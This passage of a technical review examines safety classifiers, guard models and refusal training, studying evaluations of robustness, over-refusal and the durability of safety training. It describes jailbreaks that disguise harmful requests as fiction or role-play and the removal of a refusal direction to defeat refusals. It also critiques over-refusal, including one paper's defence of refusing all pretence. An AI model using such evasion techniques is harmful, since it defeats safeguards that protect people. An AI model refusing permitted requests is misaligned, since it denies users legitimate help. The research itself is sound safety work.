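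Górski and colleagues then tested variants that each changed one thing. One gave extra weight to positive examples from rare categories. Another used mean pooling, which averages the features of all the words, whereas the main version uses the features at a single summary position. F1 here is the average over the five categories.

| Version | ID F1 | OOD F1 | OOD calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
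| Main version | 0.9111 | 0.699 | 0.092 |
| Extra weight for rare categories | 0.9136 | 0.656 | 0.133 |
| Mean pooling | 0.9138 | 0.606 | 0.109 |

The in-distribution (ID) ranking is the reverse of the out-of-distribution (OOD) ranking, so a developer who chose by ID score would have picked the worst version for unfamiliar prompts. But both rankings are uncertain. The three ID scores lie within 0.3 points of each other, and the 95% interval for the main version's OOD score, 0.49 to 0.80, includes the OOD scores of all three versions. Vulgarity also counts for a fifth of the average, although only four of the 520 prompts are vulgar.

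Hard-example weighting did not produce the worst OOD result, since all three versions used focal loss and the last one changed only the pooling. The variant with extra weight for rare categories comes closer to testing this weighting, because rare positives are often hard. It raised OOD calibration error by almost half while improving ID F1 by a quarter of a point.

Górski and colleagues conclude that focal loss improves ID scores but, when $\gamma$ is high, worsens OOD calibration. An earlier version of the classifier gave texts about self-harm an average probability of 0.81 on ID data and 0.27 on Gadzi Język. Its AUROC was still 0.94, so it had become underconfident but had lost little of its ability to distinguish these texts from others.

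Their experiments don't fully support that conclusion. Replacing focal loss with the ordinary loss lowered OOD F1 from 0.633 to 0.505, but this comparison covers F1, not calibration. They also say their search over training settings confirmed that a lower $\gamma$ helps on OOD data, but they ranked the trials by ID score. Mukhoti and colleagues had earlier found that focal loss improves calibration on ID data by reducing overconfidence, which is compatible with underconfidence on shifted data.

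The same ablations include a rough comparison of protocols. The baseline froze four of the network's twelve layers. Freezing all twelve, which is close to linear probing, lowered OOD F1 by 3.8 points, and freezing none lowered it by 5.2. That order agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding that probing often beats full fine-tuning on shifted data, although the 1.4-point gap means little on this test set.

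### Altered spelling and imitated style

Górski and colleagues also randomly removed Polish accents from the training texts, added typing errors and replaced letters with digits or look-alike characters. Such spelling changes do little to prepare a classifier for a different kind of sentence, and in early runs they raised OOD F1 only from 0.601 to 0.611. With two other language models, the effects were +5.3 and −1.3 points.

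Synthetic prompts in the style of Gadzi Język helped much more. The training set included 1,294 synthetic texts, about 5% of the total, written as instructions to a chatbot. Removing them all lowered OOD F1 from 0.633 to 0.472, the largest drop in ten ablations. Removing only the synthetic crime prompts lowered it by 4.6 points.

A larger reported gain does not show that the synthetic crime prompts helped. Górski and colleagues credit these prompts with raising F1 for crime from 0.675 to 0.985, but 505 of the 520 test prompts concern crime, so a classifier that flags every prompt as crime also scores 0.985. One of their earlier versions had reached that score before they added the synthetic crime prompts.

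They wrote the synthetic prompts to imitate the test set, much as Qu and Xie imitated a known shift in images, so the gain shows the value of knowing the target style. A separate test on PolyGuard, a translated set of prompts, better indicates whether the gain extends beyond that style. PolyGuard marks prompts that wrap a request in role-play or fiction. The classifier's F1 was 0.570 on plain prompts and 0.551 on wrapped ones, while that of Sójka, an existing Polish classifier of similar size, dropped from 0.512 to 0.425. The difference between the two drops falls just short of statistical significance.

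Gadzi Język also contains no safe text, so testing on it cannot reveal false alarms. The decision thresholds that produced the OOD score of 0.699 would flag every safe text as crime. When Górski and colleagues refitted the thresholds on data that included safe text, the false-alarm rate fell to 5.5%, but F1 on Gadzi Język also fell, to 0.496. Vocabulary caused some of the false alarms. On HateCheck-PL, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, the classifier correctly classified only 48% to 61% of texts that quote hateful language to condemn it.

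### Training guard models to judge paraphrases alike

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied guard models that score a chatbot's responses from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Small changes in wording can reverse a model's decision. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41.

Their remedy needs no labels. A language model writes several paraphrases of each response and discards those that it judges to have changed the meaning. The guard model scores the remaining paraphrases, and training pulls all the scores $p_i$ towards a common target $\hat{p}$ by minimising

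$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert p_i-\hat{p}\rvert .$$

Unlike VAT, the method does not search for the change that disturbs the prediction most, so it is closer to diversity-promoting augmentation.

Pinneri and Louizos convert the scores of a set of paraphrases to log-odds and choose the target according to their skew. If most scores are low with a tail of high ones, they use the 25th percentile. If most are high with a tail of low ones, they use the 75th, and if there is no clear skew, the 40th. For example, if five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90, the target is 0.15, whereas the two high scores pull the mean up to 0.39. Averaging the scores instead made the guard models more inclined to call everything safe and reduced their accuracy by about 1%.

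The rule follows the majority of the scores, so it is cautious only when most of them are low. If a guard model wrongly rates most versions of a harmful response as safe and correctly flags only one, the target is high, and the model is trained to rate that version as safe too.

Pinneri and Louizos trained six guard models with LoRA and did not try full fine-tuning. The flip rate below is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase reverses the decision. It is the average across three groups of responses, those first rated confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe. Accuracy and calibration are measured on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels. Each cell gives the values before and after training.

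| Guard model | Flip rate | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5% / 24.7% | 72.5% / 74.5% | 0.256 / 0.183 |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9% / 18.2% | 68.7% / 72.0% | 0.283 / 0.185 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% / 9.1% | 80.8% / 82.9% | 0.087 / 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% / 15.2% | 79.9% / 79.8% | 0.047 / 0.089 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% / 15.7% | 47.7% / 49.1% | 0.483 / 0.444 |
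| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% / 6.5% | 48.0% / 49.1% | 0.483 / 0.423 |

Consistency improved in all six models and accuracy rose in five, with an average gain of 1.6 points across all six. In Pinneri and Louizos's table, calibration error fell by up to 35% in the LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma models. In the two Granite models, which had been the best calibrated, it rose by about half in one and almost doubled in the other. Pinneri and Louizos write, however, that training maintained the Granite models' calibration and reduced calibration error by up to 40% elsewhere.

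The tests also included styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. With these styles, responses first rated confidently unsafe flipped to safe less often in all six models. Responses first rated confidently safe flipped to unsafe more often in three of the six, which means more false alarms. In Granite Guardian 8B, one of those three, the rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

Some of the measured inconsistency may have been justified. The small language model that wrote the paraphrases also checked them. In a test on sentence pairs, people rated only 64% of the pairs it accepted as close in meaning. Requiring high confidence raised this to 83%. In one published example, the original says that certain people must return to their "respective national jurisdictions", and the paraphrase says that they "should go back to their own country". It is reasonable for a guard model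 to score the paraphrase lower, but consistency training reduces that difference along with the accidental ones.

### How refusal training picks up surface cues

Chat models can pick up similar cues. Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually together with harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as

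$$\alpha\sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(\text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(\text{answer}),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the desired response and $\alpha$ sets the balance. A request for help with a fake testimonial video mentions making a video and begins with a polite phrase. The training data link the refusal to the whole request, so the model can come to associate those harmless parts with refusing.

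To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests to remove the harmful aim and keep everything else. A request about stealing documents from a locked cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had already been modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Before training, the model refused 4% of the rewritten requests. After training with $\alpha = 0.2$, it refused 71%, and the rate fell to 45% when GPT-4o reworded the requests to resemble the originals less. That decline is good evidence that wording drives the refusals. With $\alpha = 1$, the model refused at least 96% at every level of similarity, but its training data contained no examples of answering a request, so it could fit the data by refusing everything.

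They then used such rewritten requests to create harmless training data. The table compares 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The first two columns show averages over three sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones, which include school maths problems.

| Model and harmless training data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems refused |
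|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 83% | 7% | 0% |
| Llama 3, generic examples | 0.5% | 90% | 96% |
| Llama 3, matched examples | 4% | 29% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 86% | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, generic examples | 0.3% | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, matched examples | 3% | 28% | 0% |

A small set of hard harmless examples did far better than a large set of easy ones. Refusals of harmless requests fell by more than half, while the share of harmful requests answered rose by three or four percentage points. According to the paper's text, matched examples brought over-refusal below its level before training, but the averages after training are four to seven times that level. Both models still refused more than half of the requests in the hardest harmless set.

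The size of the advantage is doubtful. If a model still refuses almost every maths problem after learning from 22,000 ordinary answers, its training was probably badly balanced, and a different $\alpha$ might have helped. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a useless or garbled reply to a harmful request counts as a successful attack, and an evasive reply to a harmless one counts as an answer.

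### Harmful aims and adversarial wording

People who try to get around a chat model's safety training often disguise a harmful request, for example as part of a story. Training the model to refuse these requests can teach it another shortcut. If every request in the training data that involves a story is harmful, the model can learn to refuse any request that involves a story.

WildJailbreak, a training set that Jiang and colleagues released in 2024, addresses this by varying the aim and the wording separately. The examples in this table are invented.

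| Wording | Harmful aim: refuse | Harmless aim: answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | How to break into a neighbour's house | How to break into the film industry |
| Adversarial | The burglary request, presented as dialogue for a play | Dialogue for a play in which a burglar apologises |

When the training data contains only plain harmless requests and adversarial harmful ones, a request's aim and its wording each predict the correct response perfectly. Trivedi and colleagues' paired images posed the same problem when every digit matched its class. Adding plain harmful requests and adversarial harmless ones, in balanced numbers, makes the wording uninformative, so the model has to use the aim.

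XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, measures whether a model has learned to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. The harmless prompts are grouped by the reason for the resemblance. One group uses homonyms, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. Refusal rates for each group can show which cue causes the refusals, so they are more informative than one overall rate.

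*CHASE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that rewrites harmful requests, then trains a defender on the rewrites. The idea is the same as in the min-max objective for images, except that the attacker changes wording instead of pixels. The paper reports that this protects against a broader range of attacks than training on fixed attack templates. However, the defender also refused some safe prompts on XSTest, mainly ones that involved fiction, role-play or games.

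*CHASE* defends this pattern as a sensible response to real attacks, citing a finding that 98% of attack prompts collected from the internet involve some kind of pretence. But whether a model should refuse requests that use pretence depends on what share of them are attacks, which this figure doesn't measure. Suppose 1% of requests are attacks, 98% of those use pretence, and 5% of ordinary requests do too. About five in six requests with pretence would then be ordinary ones, and a model that refused all pretence would wrongly refuse them.

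Over-refusal tests also tend to be small. *Command-V* (2025), which compares ways of adding refusal behaviour to a model, trains on 10,000 WildJailbreak prompts and tests on 2,000 harmful and 221 harmless ones, all with adversarial wording. If a model refuses 10 of the 221 harmless prompts, its over-refusal rate is 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 8%. A test this small can detect a large increase in over-refusal but can easily miss an increase of two or three percentage points.

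### Perturbed features and flawed reasoning

Developers can also make a harmful request harder to refuse by changing the network's features while it processes the request. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) does this with the refusal direction, a direction in the feature space that is associated with refusing. For features $h$ and a refusal direction $r$ of length 1, removing that direction gives

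$$h' = h - (h\cdot r)\,r .$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $r = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The method applies this change at random during fine-tuning and trains the model to still refuse. A model that depends on a single direction would fail on such examples, so the trained model has to base its refusals on other features as well. Unlike the directions that VAT computes for each example, the refusal direction comes from the model's general behaviour.

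Because removing the signal for refusal does not teach a model when to answer, *Beyond Surface Alignment* adds 500 prompts from XSTest and a similar benchmark, OR-Bench, to the training data. It measures over-refusal on 200 other prompts from the same two benchmarks. The test prompts are new, but they follow the same patterns as the training prompts, so this is an in-distribution test. A low refusal rate on this test is weaker evidence than the same rate from a model never trained on XSTest.

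*AdvChain* (2025) trains models that write out their reasoning before answering, using examples where the difficulty is in the reasoning. Excessive caution at one step can grow over the following steps until the model refuses a harmless request. The training data include examples in which the reasoning becomes too cautious and then corrects itself. On harmless prompts from XSTest and WildJailbreak, the paper reports much less over-refusal than with conventional safety training. It also measures general ability before and after training.

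| Model | Math-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 92.8 / 93.4 | 51.3 / 49.3 | 37.6 / 36.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.0 / 96.2 | 71.4 / 69.5 | 53.0 / 52.4 |

Five of the six scores fell, by 0.6 to 2.0 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so two points on it are worth less than one problem, but the consistent direction suggests a small loss of ability in mathematics and programming.

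*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also targets reasoning, training models to examine possible unsafe meanings of an ambiguous request without letting those meanings determine the response. According to the paper, this makes the models more robust to attacks that supply the beginning of their output.

These methods try to reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models and found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests, which suggests that the two can vary independently. One model, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. But the models differ in size, data and training, so the result does not rule out a trade-off when a developer changes one setting in one model. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, where only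 the harmless data changed, over-refusal fell and harmful compliance rose slightly.

### Safety training after later fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune a chat model for their own purposes, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. This resembles the loss of robustness in fine-tuned image models, except that the chat model usually learned the lost behaviour in an earlier round of fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

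Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether safety training lasts longer if it starts during pretraining. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The safety data included harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In some runs, the data also marked harmful passages with a special tag. They introduced this data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%, and used only safe text before then. They pretrained a fourth model on safe text alone. All the models later had the same instruction and safety training, followed by one pass through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

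Immediately after pretraining, the model that had seen only safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt. Sam and colleagues relate this to earlier evidence that a model with no knowledge of harmful content struggles to recognise it. The safest models at that stage had first received safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining.

The paper is inconsistent about which starting point for the safety data gave the best results after the maths fine-tuning. The best start is 20% to 60% in its summary but the beginning or 20% in its description of the results, so only 20% appears in both. A later start also meant less safety data in total, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

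Adding safety data early in training did not make the models less useful. They refused fewer ordinary requests when the safety data was introduced earlier. Their average accuracy on seven tests of general ability was 37.2% with safety data from the start of training, 36.7% when it was introduced 20% of the way through, 35.6% when it was introduced 60% of the way through, and 36.1% without it.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, asked the same question about trained abilities in general. They pretrained small models on web text, trained them on a target set, such as texts about music, and then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. For early exposure, they also included some of the target data in pretraining. They measured the loss on the target data after this fine-tuning, so the experiments did not test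 refusals directly.

Early exposure hardly changed the loss immediately after target training, but it clearly reduced the loss after the chemistry fine-tuning. With the total amount of target data fixed, moving some of it into pretraining made the model worse at first but better after the later fine-tuning. If safety training behaves the same way, a developer who tests a model just before release cannot tell how well its refusals will last.

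Feng and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of a feature is the product $ab$ of one weight from each layer. Suppose the target task needs $ab = 1$ and the loss is $(ab-1)^2$. The gradients are $2(ab-1)b$ for $a$ and $2(ab-1)a$ for $b$. If both weights are zero, so are both gradients, and target training cannot create the feature. It has to alter features that other tasks share, and later fine-tuning overwrites them. If early exposure has already raised each weight to 0.1, target training can strengthen the feature.

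Later fine-tuning does not change that feature if the fine-tuning data never activate it, as in Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion. The weights of a real network are rarely exactly zero, so early exposure probably makes less difference than the linear model predicts.

The experiment closest to safety used Tülu 3, a mixture of instruction data that includes safety examples, as the target set. Early exposure improved the trade-off between retaining the mixture and learning the new task, though retention was measured on the whole mixture rather than on the safety examples alone. With FLAN, another instruction set, early exposure did not improve how well a one-billion-parameter model retained the target data. This exception weakens the case for expecting the same benefit in safety training, because instruction data is more like refusal data than music data is.

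Feng and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, for the target training of a model with 135 million parameters. Early exposure helped with both methods. Full fine-tuning generally gave the better trade-off between retaining the target data and learning the new task, so using LoRA did not make the results of target training more durable.
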